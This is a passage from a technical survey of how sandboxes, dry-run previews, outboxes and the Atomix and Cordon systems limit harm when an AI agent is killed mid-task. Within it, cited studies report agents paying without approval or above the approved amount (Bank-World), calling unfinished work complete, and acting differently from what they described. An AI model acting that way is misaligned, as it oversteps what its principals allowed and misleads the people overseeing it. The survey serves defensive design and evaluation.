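Whether killing the agent can interrupt a commit depends on which process performs the commit. In YoloFS, the user's command-line tool commits the changes, so killing the agent doesn't interrupt the commit, although a power cut would. BranchFS runs its own background process, which can finish a commit after the agent that requested it has died. Aegis OS can run as a separate background service or as a program that the agent's harness starts, and in the second case a kill may end both the harness and Aegis OS. Sandlock's supervisor runs inside the command's parent process, so if that parent is the harness, a hard kill of the harness also ends the supervisor.

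Dong and colleagues give the clearest rule for a crash. A DeltaBox checkpoint becomes available for restoring only at the final step, when the system registers it. If the system crashes earlier, nothing refers to the partial checkpoint, and the older ones are unharmed. Registration is effectively an atomic switch, but it protects checkpoints inside the sandbox, and Dong and colleagues describe no commit back to the user's own files. The finished work still has to be copied out, and a hard kill during a plain copy could leave a mix of old and new files.

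Zhong and colleagues explain how staged changes in YoloFS survive a crash, but not what happens if the commit stops halfway. The tool applies the changes path by path, so an interrupted commit could leave only some of them in place. The session journal holds much of what a recovery program would need, but running the commit again could undo changes already made. Suppose the agent swapped two real files, and the tool is killed after carrying out the swap but before clearing the journal. On the next mount, the journal still contains the swap, and a second commit would reverse it. Safe recovery would need a record of which steps had already taken effect.

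Wang and Zheng call the BranchFS commit atomic, but they describe it as applying the deletions, then copying the changed files, and then invalidating the other branches. They do not say what prevents a crash between those steps from leaving a partial result. If the agent had moved a file by copying it and deleting the original, a crash after the deletions could leave the file in neither place. The copy would still be in the branch, so a person who knew where to look could recover it. The Sandlock paper also does not discuss what happens if the supervisor dies during a commit.

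Zhao also says that Aegis OS writes its changes atomically, but the description of the commit doesn't name a mechanism for this. The test used ten batches, each with one clean file and one conflicting file. Aegis OS refused all ten and left the real files untouched, which is good evidence that it checks for conflicts before it writes anything. The test gives no evidence that the commit stays atomic if a crash interrupts the writing.

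A buyer or builder can find out whether the commit is atomic by running the kind of kill test that Jarmak and others have run on agents. The tester stages the three price files, kills the committing process after each write, runs whatever recovery the system offers, and checks that the files are all old or all new.

### When the real files have changed

Staging relies on the real files staying as they were when the agent began. People and other agents often change them before the commit, and a kill makes this more likely because the staged work may then sit for days before anyone reviews it.

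BranchFS prevents merge conflicts by making the starting files read-only for as long as branches exist, so nobody can edit them while the agent is working. If a hard kill leaves the agent's branch in place and nothing aborts it, the workspace could stay locked.

YoloFS relies on other tools to handle conflicts. Its commit installs the staged version of each changed file, which could overwrite edits the user made to the same file during the run. The review compares the staged files with the current real ones, so an attentive user might notice the conflict.

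Aegis OS uses a three-way merge. For each file, it compares the version from the start of the task, the current version outside the sandbox and the agent's version. If the person and the agent changed different lines, it combines the changes. If they changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it refuses the whole commit and reports the line numbers. The refusal itself is harmless, but after a kill no agent is left to resolve the conflict, so a person has to resolve it or discard the work.

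Merging changes to different lines can also go wrong. While the agent converts the shop's prices from dollars to cents, an employee adds a new item to the price list as 8, meaning 8 dollars. They changed different lines, so the merge succeeds, and the shop sells the new item for 8 cents.

Zhao deals with such cases by running a check on the merged files before the commit. In ten trials, one agent renamed a function while another added a call to it under its old name. The line-by-line merge reported no conflicts, but the compiler caught the error in all ten. A compiler would accept a price of 8, though, so the shop would need its own check, such as a rule that no price may fall by more than half in one commit.

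There is also a short gap between checking the real files and writing to them. If an editor autosaves a file in that gap, the commit can overwrite the new text. To prevent this, the committing program has to lock the files or recheck each one just before replacing it, and any lock must be released if the program dies.

### What a sandbox cannot take back

Staging works because the changes stay in a place the system controls. Deleting the private layer cannot undo anything the agent has already sent outside that place.

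Suppose the agent edits code in its private layer and uses Git to push the result to a shared server. The operator then kills the agent and discards the layer. The real files on the operator's machine are unchanged, but the new code is still on the server, and colleagues may already be using it. Discarding the layer also makes the problem harder to spot, because it deletes the local copy of what the agent pushed. Aegis OS requires approval before a push for this reason.

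A read can do harm that no rollback can undo, such as when an agent reads a password and sends it to a stranger. Leaks of this kind made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed. YoloFS therefore controls some reads before they happen. When a command tries to open a file that the rules don't cover, the filesystem pauses the command and asks the user. If no answer comes in time, it denies access.

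Network requests are the largest gap. DeltaBox keeps the agent's connections in a separate process so that they survive a rollback, but it doesn't undo any changes on the remote server. Dong and colleagues point out that the agent can safely repeat some requests after a restore, such as downloading a software package. For a request that changes a remote database, they say the sandbox needs outside help, through transactions run by the service, outputs held back until later, or new actions that compensate for the old ones. Cordon and Atomix, two other systems from 2026, apply transactions to the tool calls themselves.

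## Dry runs and previews

Some services offer a dry run, a call that reports what an action would do without doing it. The agent can use dry runs to explore and correct its mistakes before it changes anything outside the sandbox. This helps with systems the sandbox can't make a private copy of, such as a cloud provider's servers or another company's ticket system.

Suppose an agent has to move a customer to a new plan and doesn't know which of three similar products is right. Without a preview, it may create a subscription, notice the wrong price and cancel it, and a kill between those two calls leaves the customer paying for the mistake. A preview shows the agent the price before it creates anything, so a kill at that point leaves nothing to clean up. If the agent spends ten minutes choosing and two seconds on the real call, a kill can do harm only during those two seconds.

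The preview does not protect the real call itself, or the gaps between calls in a job that needs several.

### Terraform: plan, then apply

HashiCorp's Terraform builds and changes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Its `plan` command looks up the resources Terraform already manages, compares them with the description, and lists the resources to create, change or destroy. Planning changes no resources, according to HashiCorp, and an operator can save the plan and later apply only the changes it lists.

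A Terraform plan can't show details that the cloud provider assigns, such as a new object's identifier, so it marks them "known after apply". HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* also lists errors that may appear only in the real run, including duplicate names, resource limits, network faults and changes made outside Terraform.

To apply a plan, Terraform locks its state file (its record of the resources it manages), carries out the steps, updates the file and releases the lock. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* gives a default limit of ten operations at once, so a kill can interrupt several. If a step fails, Terraform records what it has changed and unlocks the file, but it does not roll back the finished steps. After a hard kill, it can't record its changes or unlock the file.

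In the log from HashiCorp's tutorial, Terraform creates a storage bucket in two seconds and three servers in 33 to 53 seconds. A kill after 20 seconds would leave a finished bucket and three servers that the provider may go on building and billing for. If Terraform had not recorded the servers in its state file, the next run would build three more. In *Provisioning Terraform via ssh can result in corrupted files*, a user of HashiCorp's forum reports finding such orphaned resources daily because the connection to the machine running Terraform kept dying. This is only one user's experience, but it is consistent with how Terraform works.

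Later in the tutorial, Terraform replaces a server by destroying the old one, which takes 40 seconds, and then building a new one, which takes 42. A kill between the two steps leaves the user with one fewer server. The plan shows this order, so a careful reviewer could spot the danger and use the Terraform setting that builds the replacement first.

A kill can also leave the state file locked, which blocks the next run. HashiCorp's *Recovering from State Disasters* advises operators not to force the lock open until they are certain what happened to the process that held it. HashiCorp's *terraform force-unlock command* notes that forcing the lock open doesn't change the infrastructure. Any half-built servers therefore still need attention.

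### Kubernetes: a rehearsal on the real server

Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines and stores an object for each thing it should run or configure. In a server-side dry run, the caller sends the server the real request with one extra parameter. The server checks the caller's permission, fills in defaults, merges the change with the existing object and applies the cluster's own rules. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it then returns the object it would have stored, without storing it. The command-line tool also has a weaker client-side mode, described in Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), which prints the object without sending it to the server.

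A server-side dry run skips whatever happens after storage. When Kubernetes stores a real object, other parts of the system choose a machine, download the program and start it. A dry run can therefore succeed even when no machine has room for the program. Some generated values, such as identifiers and network addresses, will probably differ in the real run, so an agent shouldn't copy them from the preview into later calls.

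Each write covers one object, and Kubernetes offers no transaction across several. If an agent is killed after applying three of five objects, three are new and two are old or missing. Kubernetes is still running and starts acting on this mixed state.

Previewing all five steps in advance can mislead the agent too. The first dry run stores nothing, so the second runs against a cluster without the first change. If the second step edits an object that the first would create, its preview fails with a "not found" error, although the real sequence would work. A staged workspace doesn't have this problem, because each step runs on the results of the earlier ones.

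Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so an operator can't rely on Kubernetes permissions to let an agent preview a change but not make it. Enforcing that limit would take a separate program between the agent and the server that forwards only dry runs.

### The Agent-First Tool API

Terraform and Kubernetes were designed for engineers. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) build previews into tools for language models in a system that manages work orders for chains of shops. A tool can have up to six phases: search, choose among the matches, preview, execute, verify the result and recover from errors.

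In one example, an agent wants a ticket for a broken coffee machine at the "downtown branch". The preview matches that phrase to a store with a confidence of 0.95, assigns the job to Zhang Wei, who works the morning shift, and asks for confirmation without creating a ticket. A second call, `execute`, creates ticket T-2024-0055. A tool with a verify phase would then read the ticket back and compare it with the request.

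A kill before or during the preview leaves no ticket. Execution runs inside a transaction, so a kill during it should leave either a whole ticket or none. For 24 hours by default, an idempotency key stops a repeated request from creating a second ticket. A kill after execution leaves the ticket in place but unverified, and Zhang Wei may already be acting on it. Pan and Hou did not test any of these cases with a kill.

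Riskier calls wait for a person's approval. The system saves each request and carries it out once the approver accepts. Pan and Hou don't describe anything that withdraws a saved request when its agent is killed. A manager approving requests in the morning could therefore trigger an action requested by an agent that an operator killed overnight. A builder can prevent this by cancelling a run's pending requests whenever someone kills the run.

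Of the system's 85 tools, 40 can change something and only 25 offer a preview, so at least 15 of the 40 have none. Pan and Hou list ticket creation among the tools with no preview, despite the worked example. Even when a tool has a preview, the protocol lets the agent skip it.

Pan and Hou compared their design with conventional interfaces on 50 tasks, using MiniMax-M2.7 for both. Two people judged the results. The agent completed 44 tasks with the new tools and 32 with the old ones, and needed human help in 3 tasks instead of 11. Average latency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds. Pan and Hou tested the whole design at once, so the results don't separate out the preview's contribution. Errors from invented or wrong identifiers fell from 14 to 2, which suggests that much of the gain came from the search phases.

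### When the world changes after the preview

A preview can be out of date by the time the action runs. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the user saves a plan to upload a file to a storage bucket, then deletes the bucket by hand and applies the plan. The upload fails, which is harmless. It would be worse if the action succeeded but did something the preview hadn't shown. For example, an agent might preview "delete all inactive accounts" when 12 accounts match, then run it after a faulty update has marked 300 as inactive. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the same problem on web pages, which can change between an agent's look and its click, so that the click does something else.

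*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) uses 66 realistic tasks to study agents that check something and act on it after it may have changed. This weakness appeared in 12% of the action sequences the agents carried out. Combining three remedies reduced the figure only to 8%: rewording the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools so that less can happen between a check and its use.

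The service can close the gap more firmly by tying each preview to the version of the data it used. For the plan change, this could work as follows:

1. The agent asks the billing provider to preview the move to the 120-dollar plan. The provider reads the customer's subscription, now at version 41, and the price list, at version 7.
2. The provider returns the expected result and a token that identifies this exact request and those two versions.
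3. A person or a program reviews the result.
4. The agent sends back the token and asks the provider to execute.
5. In a single transaction, the provider checks both versions and makes the change, which moves the subscription to version 42. If either version has changed since the preview, it refuses and changes nothing, and the agent has to ask for a new preview.

The token has to cover everything the preview depended on. If it covered only the subscription, the provider could raise the price after the review and charge the customer an amount nobody had approved.

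A kill before the fourth step leaves an unused token, but after a later kill, it's unclear whether the change went through. If it did, the subscription moved to version 42, so the provider will refuse the token if a surviving program resends it. The provider would also refuse it if somebody else had changed the subscription, so the surviving program still has to check the subscription to find out what happened.

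Terraform and Kubernetes each provide part of this. A saved Terraform plan contains the exact actions and a serial number from the state file. Terraform rejects the plan if that number is out of date, as a forum reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains. The hosted version discards such plans automatically, according to HashiCorp's *modes and options*. But the number tracks only Terraform's own records, so deleting the bucket by hand didn't change it, and Terraform still tried the upload.

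In Kubernetes, a dry-run update returns the object's current version. If the caller includes that version in the real update, the server rejects the update when the object has changed since the dry run. An agent could still preview one edit and send another, and the version check doesn't cover other objects that the preview may have relied on.

Pan and Hou's approval step keeps the request from changing, but they don't describe checking again whether circumstances have changed. If a manager approves the coffee machine ticket in the evening, it still goes to Zhang Wei, whose shift ended hours earlier.

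### What previews leave out

A preview can have side effects. In Kubernetes, the component that enforces quotas normally deducts from the available quota while it checks a request, so a dry run that left this behavior unchanged could use up quota for something that never gets built. The designers had to find and change such components. For outside add-ons, the server refuses the dry run unless the add-on declares that it is safe, but this protection fails if the declaration is wrong. If a service lacks these safeguards, a tester should compare its records before and after a preview, because a kill during a preview is harmless only if the preview changes nothing.

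Most previews also cover only one service. A ticket system can show that a ticket will close, but not that a separate program will then send the customer a survey. Checks that never contact the live system miss even more. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a Terraform file that passes the syntax check but fails to deploy because it names an outdated machine image.

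Some services offer no preview. One substitute is a world model, which predicts the result of an action. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) lets an agent choose at each step between acting and simulating, and reports that current agents fail to use the simulations for foresight. Even a capable world model can't reliably predict results that depend on facts only the service holds, such as whether a customer's card has expired.

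The agent's description of its next action is not a safe substitute for a dry run either. In the formative study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was carrying out a different action from the one the agent had described.

No published study seems to have measured how often service previews match what later happens. This would be fairly easy to measure in Kubernetes, where the dry run and the real request both return the full object. A tester could compare the two objects field by field, then check an hour later whether the program is running.

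### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the content of an approval screen matters. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file it built from raw invoice rows. The file name and recipient look fine. The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four screens, and each volunteer judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

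| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but reviewers with the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The last screen's advantage over the full log is uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

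Other studies also found that people can be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

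Reviewers often see less than these volunteers did. Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In 31 of their 290 reports of file misuse, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, and in 80 the user had turned prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people who leave prompts on may also approve out of habit or fatigue.

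A program can do part of the review without getting tired. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, and it caught 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block any call that broke the user's restriction or that it could not evaluate, one agent's share of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

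## Holding back messages, payments and other outside effects

A preview or sandbox can't take back a request that has left the machine, so the closest equivalent to staging is to hold the request before it leaves. The tool saves the agent's email or payment, and a separate program sends it when the rest of the task is ready.

### The outbox

These requests wait in a store that engineers call an outbox. Ordinary business software uses one when a program has to update a database and also send a message. AWS's *Transactional outbox pattern* calls this a dual write. A failure between the two parts leaves one done without the other. Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox* (2025) recommends saving the message in the same database and the same transaction as the update, so that the database keeps both or neither. A separate process, the relay, then reads the outbox and sends the messages.

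In an example from arc42's *transactional outbox*, an order service uses one transaction to mark an order as paid and save a message about it in an outbox. If the service crashes right afterwards, the message stays in the outbox and goes out on restart.

An agent's email usually has to wait longer, until the whole task or a self-contained part of it commits. Suppose an agent moves a customer's delivery to Friday and emails her about it. The outbox could work like this:

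1. The agent calls the email tool, which saves the email in the outbox and marks it "held".
2. The tool replies that the email is queued, and the agent carries on with the task.
3. When the task is finished and has passed any checks, the commit changes the mark on all of its messages from "held" to "ready" in one database transaction.
4. The relay sends each ready message and then marks it "sent".

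| When the agent dies | What the outbox contains | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool saves the email | Nothing | The customer gets no email |
| After saving, before the commit | A held email | The email stays unsent |
| After the commit, before release | A ready email | The relay sends it |
| During release | A ready email that the mail server may already have | The relay finishes sending it and marks it "sent" |
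| After release | A sent email | Nothing, because the email has already gone |

The customer never gets an email about a change that the agent didn't finish. But if the kill comes after the agent moves the delivery but before the commit, she gets no email about the move and waits at home on the wrong day. Holding the delivery change in the same outbox would prevent that, as long as the agent doesn't need the booking system's answer to continue.

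The table covers only cases where the relay survives, but the relay can crash too. Richardson describes a relay that crashes after sending a message but before recording that it has done so, and therefore sends the message again when it restarts. If the relay instead marked the message as sent before sending it, a crash between the two steps would lose the message. A duplicate bank transfer is more serious than a duplicate delivery notice, so for payments the relay needs either a bank that recognises repeated requests or a rule to stop and ask a person.

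Killing a run should cancel its held messages, just as it should cancel requests waiting for a manager's approval. Otherwise, a restarted harness could commit the messages.

### Waiting a little longer before sending

An operator may also want to stop messages that the agent has already committed. If she kills an agent because it has been writing nonsense to customers, but its task committed two seconds earlier, the relay will still send the messages. Delayed sending gives her time to react, because the relay waits, say, ten minutes after the commit, and a kill during that time cancels any unsent messages. Many email programs offer the same protection for a few seconds as "undo send".

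The delay before sending has to depend on the kind of message. Ten minutes is too long for a login code, and it makes a notice that a meeting starts in five minutes useless. While a message waits, the agent's records also don't match the outside world. *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* on morling.dev describes this as eventual consistency.

A longer wait also gives an approval more time to lapse. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover the effect the agent carried out. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on changed, such as when a script was rewritten. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check the approval at the moment it makes the effect permanent.

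In one test, coding agents prepared a bug fix for release, and the approval to publish it was then withdrawn. A service that checked only whether the code had changed published all 12 of the withdrawn releases from three leading models, while one that rechecked the approval published none. The recheck can also cover whether someone has cancelled the branch of work that produced the effect. A designer could treat a killed run as a cancelled branch so that the last check before sending would stop its messages, though Santos-Grueiro did not test that use.

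### Atomix: some effects wait and others run at once

Holding back everything would prevent an agent from finding out whether a hotel has a free room. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats effects differently depending on how well they can be reversed. It is a layer between the harness and its tools. A short piece of code around each tool, called an adapter, specifies which class the tool's effect belongs to.

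| Class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Atomix saves the change and returns a "staged" reply | Atomix applies the change | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible | Reserving a hotel room | The tool runs at once and returns the real reply | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Irreversible and held | Sending an email, transferring money | Atomix holds the call and returns a "queued" reply | Atomix makes the call | Atomix drops the call |

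An optional fourth class covers payment services that recognise repeated requests. Those calls also run at once.

The right class isn't always obvious. An agent can delete a chat message it has posted, but people may already have read it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared vocabulary for tools to declare how reversible their calls are, and it explicitly covers disclosure for this reason.

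Atomix separates four events that most harnesses run together:

- **Execute.** The agent calls its tools. Atomix records which resources each call reads or may change.
- **Seal.** Once no call is still running, the harness declares the transaction complete. If a tool tries to add another effect after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
- **Check.** Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
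- **Settle.** Atomix commits or aborts, and handles each effect according to its class.

The check matters when several agents work at once. Each transaction *T* has a number *e*(*T*) that gives its place in the order. For each resource *r*, such as one hotel reservation, the harness keeps a marker, frontier(*r*), which it may raise to a given number only when every lower-numbered transaction on *r* has finished. *T* can commit only if

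frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* that *T* has read or may change.

If transactions 7 and 8 involve the same reservation, 8 waits for 7. If 7 changes the reservation after 8 has read it, Atomix aborts 8 and retries it with the new details. An agent working on a different hotel doesn't have to wait.

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate this with a holiday booking. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel room and a rental car, and then sends a confirmation email. The three reservations run at once and return real confirmations, while Atomix holds the email. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the others and drops the email.

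This design handles a hard kill less well than a failed flight booking. The Atomix prototype runs inside the harness's own process, so a hard kill stops both. If the kill comes during the execute step, after all three reservations, nobody receives a false confirmation, but the reservations still exist and nothing is left to cancel them. A kill between the seal and the settle step has the same result. If the kill comes during the settle step, the email may or may not have been sent. Unless a separate program undoes the reservations or they expire, the traveller could end up with three bookings she doesn't know about and a hotel cancellation fee.

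Mohammadi and colleagues ran a small kill test on one adapter backed by a SQLite database, with 50 trials at each of four points. Kills before the effect ran always lost the effect, even when Atomix had already logged it as pending. Kills after it ran lost nothing, and no kill caused a duplicate. Losing a held email is usually the right result when someone kills an agent before the commit. Losing it after the commit is a fault, because the bookings are final and the traveller never hears about them. Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that the prototype has full crash-safe exactly-once behaviour, in which every effect happens exactly once despite crashes.

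### Five hundred emails that should not go out

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether holding a message prevents it from being sent. Each trial mixed reversible steps with a message to a real mail or web receiver. Then a failed tool, a rejected alternative plan, an out-of-date read, a veto from a final check, or a timeout should have stopped the message. They ran 100 trials of each kind, so every method faced 500 invalid sends.

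| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 500 | Every message leaves at once |
| Compensation alone | 400 | It acts after the message has gone |
| Atomix with the message in the wrong class | 300 | Atomix never holds the message |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | Retries after a failure or timeout send the message |
| Atomix | 0 | It holds the message until commit |
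| Try-Confirm-Cancel, fully wired | 0 | The tool sends only on a separate confirmation |
| Locks, a log and rollback, fully wired | 0 | An explicit gate holds the message |

In a matching set of trials, every method delivered all 500 valid messages, so the zeros don't come from blocking everything. The two rivals did as well as Atomix once the researchers had set them up to handle email, which suggests that the protection comes from holding the message, whichever system does it. But the setup has to cover every tool. In a separate test, Try-Confirm-Cancel protected only the database, and it sent an email for every rejected plan. The researchers' main argument for Atomix over its rivals is that it needs less code for each tool.

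The 300 messages were sent under the wrong class. If an adapter treats an email as reversible, the email is sent immediately and no later step can undo that. When an adapter's builder is unsure how to class an effect, it is safer to risk holding it unnecessarily.

None of the five causes was a hard kill. Atomix was running in every trial and could abort, so the count of zero doesn't cover a crash in the middle of a release. The count also includes only messages that Atomix had classified before they were sent.

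Holding effects didn't clearly help agents finish their work, either. On customer-service tasks where each call had a 30% chance of a fault, agents using Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for agents using checkpoint replay.

### Cordon: judging the whole task before release

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that combines an outbox with staged files, called shadow state. The system examines the whole task before it applies any file change or releases any message. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is permitted on its own, but Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the log, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears in it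 word for word.

An agent with a command line could bypass an outbox by contacting a mail server directly. Cordon mostly prevents this by blocking network access for commands unless a tool declares that it needs access. Commands with access go through a proxy with a list of approved hosts. Requests to approved hosts apparently still go out immediately, and Cordon only records them.

A separate service on the same machine keeps Cordon's records, so they can survive if the agent is killed. Chen and colleagues give a rule for each state a crash might leave a task in.

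| State at the crash | What Cordon does on recovery |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that any tool ran | Aborts the task |
| Running, with some results saved | Asks a person to review it |
| Being checked | Checks it again |
| Approved, with a saved list of changes | Completes the file changes if the staged files still match the list, and otherwise rolls back |
| Committed, aborted or rolled back | Leaves it alone, except for unfinished outbox entries |

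Unsent and cancelled messages in the outbox stay that way. If Cordon had already dispatched a message, it resends it only with evidence that the earlier attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves a record for a person. Richardson's relay resends without that evidence, which risks a duplicate. *Agent libOS*, like Cordon, blocks automatic repeats until it has evidence of what happened.

Checking the task again is sensible after a power cut but could be wrong after a deliberate kill. An operator may stop an agent for a reason that Cordon's policy doesn't cover. Unless the kill command also aborts the task, the task may then pass the second check, and Cordon would release the messages the operator wanted to stop.

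Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, including hidden writes to security settings, leaks of secrets and mass deletions. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 before commit, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. The same team wrote the workflows and built Cordon, so outside testers might find cases it misses.

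These runs test whether Cordon can detect a running agent's attempt to violate policy. They don't test kills. Chen and colleagues also tested rollback in 15 trials where an agent took a bad step and Cordon reversed it. All 15 tasks could continue afterwards, and the typical rollback took about 4 milliseconds. But those trials didn't crash Cordon, and they report no kill tests of the recovery rules in the table.

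### Two purchases that cannot go through together

Suppose an agent has to buy a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable hotel room. The outbox can hold both purchases until the plan is complete, but it then has to release them to two companies whose systems are not connected.

The relay sends the flight purchase first and the hotel purchase second. If it dies in between, the traveller has a flight but no room. Sending both at once doesn't help, because each company decides separately, and the airline may accept after the hotel has refused. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that no program above the tools can remove this gap. Atomix retries the second call a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which failed.

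How bad the gap is depends on what caused it. If the agent dies and the relay keeps running, the relay completes the second purchase. If the relay dies too, somebody can restart it, although the room may be sold by then. If the hotel sells its last room a second after the flight purchase, the traveller has a flight but no room, even though no process has died.

The two companies could close the gap by accepting purchases in two steps, a method called two-phase commit. Each company first makes a binding promise to complete the sale. Once both have promised, the relay tells both to go ahead. If the relay crashes after telling only one, that sale is complete and the other is still promised. The restarted relay can safely finish the job because the hotel can no longer refuse. In practice, a hotel will put a time limit on its promise, so the gap returns if the relay is down for longer than that.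 Ordinary mail servers and most web services don't support this method.

### Reversible steps first, one irreversible step last

If the services can't cooperate, the agent's tools can complete all the reversible steps first and leave a single irreversible step for the end. Somebody can still cancel everything until that step runs, and a kill after it can't interrupt anything because all the steps are done.

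*Revisable by Design* (2026) supports this order with an argument about a different kind of interruption, a user who changes her instructions halfway through a task. It divides actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can be offset at some loss, and those that can't be offset. The loss from changing course then depends on which actions the agent has already taken. According to the paper, a better model or planner can't reduce that loss, and only better tools or moving the irreversible steps later can. That seems slightly too strong, since a good planner might well move those steps to the end.

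A system can enforce part of this order. The gate in *MemTX* (2026) blocks an irreversible call while the plan behind it is still tentative. In the paper's example, an agent can't issue a refund until it has committed its conclusion that the customer is eligible for one.

The cheap trip is a harder case because it has two irreversible purchases. Suppose the flight costs 400 dollars, the room costs 300, and the limit on harm is 50. If the agent is killed between the two purchases, the traveller may lose 400 dollars if it bought the flight first, or 300 if it bought the room first. Both losses exceed the limit, so the designer has to change the task.

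One way is to pay a little more for a room with free cancellation. The agent books the room first and buys the flight last. If it is killed between the two, somebody can still cancel the room for free before the deadline. Another way is to buy the flight and room as a package from one travel company, in a single request. The company then has to deal with the airline and the hotel, but it can absorb a loss that the traveller can't. If neither is possible, the agent should start with the purchase that does less harm on its own, and the outbox should contain the second one so that the relay can finish it.

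Even with the flexible room, the task has a second irreversible step, the confirmation email. A kill between the flight purchase and the email leaves the traveller with a complete trip but no message, which is a minor problem if the airline sends its own. If the email went first, a kill before the purchase could send her to the airport without a ticket. As an exception to the rule, then, steps may follow the main irreversible one if the customer can do without them, and a message that reports a purchase should always follow the purchase.

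### Planning on a "queued" reply

While an effect is held, the agent doesn't get its real result. When Atomix returns "queued" for a bank transfer, the agent doesn't know whether the account exists or whether the bank will accept the payment. It has to plan the remaining steps as if the transfer will succeed.

Agents also tend to assume that an action is finished once the call returns, which *RECEIPT* (2026) calls the "return assumption". *HINTBench* (2026) has a category for agents that report unfinished work as complete, such as telling the user that an order has been submitted when it is still a draft. If an agent told a customer that her refund was on its way while the refund was still in the outbox, a kill before the commit would make the statement false. Cordon therefore counts the agent's final answer to the user as an outside effect too.

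Current models still make related mistakes with requests that are waiting for approval. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models simulated banking work in which some payments needed approval through a queue. In nine closely checked tasks, Gemini 4 Argon acted without prior approval in 12 of the 64 attempts that went ahead with a payment or similar action, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61, GPT-6.1 Sol in 8 of 63, and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In one case, Gemini read that a revised request was still pending but transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650. The agents' payment tool worked without approval. An outbox has to control that tool itself, because asking the agent to wait is not enough.

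Clearer tool replies should help, such as "saved, not sent, will go out when the task commits" instead of "queued". When the next step needs only a value from the missing answer, the agent can also use a placeholder. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), one call can refer to the result of an earlier call in the same turn before the agent has seen that result. An outbox could do the same, replacing a placeholder in a held email with the real booking number just before sending it.

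A placeholder doesn't help when the agent has to read the answer before deciding what to do. Suppose it has to email three suppliers for prices and order from the cheapest. If the outbox holds the emails until the task is complete, the suppliers never reply and the task never finishes. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests whether agents make good use of waiting time, such as by doing other work. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests whether they correct their work when a late result replaces a provisional one, but neither skill helps while the outbox is holding the emails.

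The designer has to split the task at that point, so that the requests for prices commit first and the order commits separately after the replies arrive. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend units of roughly this size, larger than one call and smaller than a long workflow. Each split adds a period when a kill would leave some effects final and the rest of the task undone. A kill between these two parts leaves three suppliers with unanswered quotes, which is usually harmless. If each supplier charged 200 dollars to prepare a quote, the same kill would cost the company 600 dollars and leave it with nothing ordered.

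## Undoing finished actions after the agent is dead

Holding back an effect works only until the effect is released. If the agent is killed after a hotel has accepted a booking or a bank has moved money, the booking or transfer stands, and somebody has to undo it without the agent.

One way to undo a finished action is to restore the old state from a saved copy, such as by replacing an edited file with its earlier version. The other is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund for a charge. Any changes that remain afterwards are the residue.

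*Can You Undo It?* sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly: somebody recorded the old state in full, whoever undoes the change already has the right to write the old state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A private file with a backup can meet all three, but a hotel booking can't, because the hotel has already seen it.

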